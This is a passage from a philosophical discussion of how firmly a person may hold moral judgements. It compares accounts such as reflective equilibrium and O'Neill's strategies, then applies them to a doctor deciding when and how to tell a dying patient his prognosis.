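| Basic moral certainty | Without hesitation, in clear cases such as the proposal to take the man's kidneys | A doubt about whether this is a clear case |
| Reflective equilibrium | As firmly as her other beliefs support the judgement, if some of them have independent support | A case, principle or finding that doesn't fit |
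| Williams's confidence | Without going through the reasons each time | Discovering that she believes it only because it suited those who taught her |
| O'Neill's strategies | Firmly enough to decide, once she has compared her description of the case with other people's and applied her principles to it | A description from someone else that she can't fairly dismiss |

Basic moral certainty offers the most firmness, but only by exempting a few judgements from revision on the evidence, so it helps the doctor little with judgements she admits she might revise. Reflective equilibrium and Williams's confidence do apply to those judgements, but the consultants of 1961 could have claimed both. Widening the equilibrium or asking how a belief arose makes that claim harder to sustain, though a complacent person can do either badly. O'Neill's strategies justify less by themselves and are most useful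 for checking whether the support that the other accounts describe is as good as it seems.

Firmness can also mean either how decisively a person acts or how much it would take to change her mind, and she can be firm in the first sense without being firm in the second. A surgeon may cut without hesitating and still stop at once if the anaesthetist speaks. Cutting hesitantly because she might be wrong would make her more likely to hurt the patient. Similarly, a doctor who admits that her judgement could be mistaken has no reason to mumble the prognosis or tell only half of it. Her doubts should affect whether she speaks, and what she watches for while she does, more than how clearly she speaks.

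How much doubt she can tolerate depends partly on whether she could still correct a mistake in time. The stopping rule takes account of the harm a mistake would do, and some mistakes do more harm because nobody can undo them. She can't make the man forget a prognosis once he has heard it. If she stays silent, she can still tell him later, but not if he dies or grows too confused to make arrangements for his children. Waiting until the evening so that his wife can be there still leaves her free to tell him or not. If she waits month after month because the question remains unsettled, she will eventually lose the chance to tell him while he can still act on it.

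When she does speak, she can give him a chance to correct her. He has said he wants to know everything, and she is justified in taking him at his word. She might first tell him that the scan shows the cancer has spread, then pause before saying how long he is likely to live. If he lifts his hand and asks her to leave the rest until his wife arrives, she should stop.
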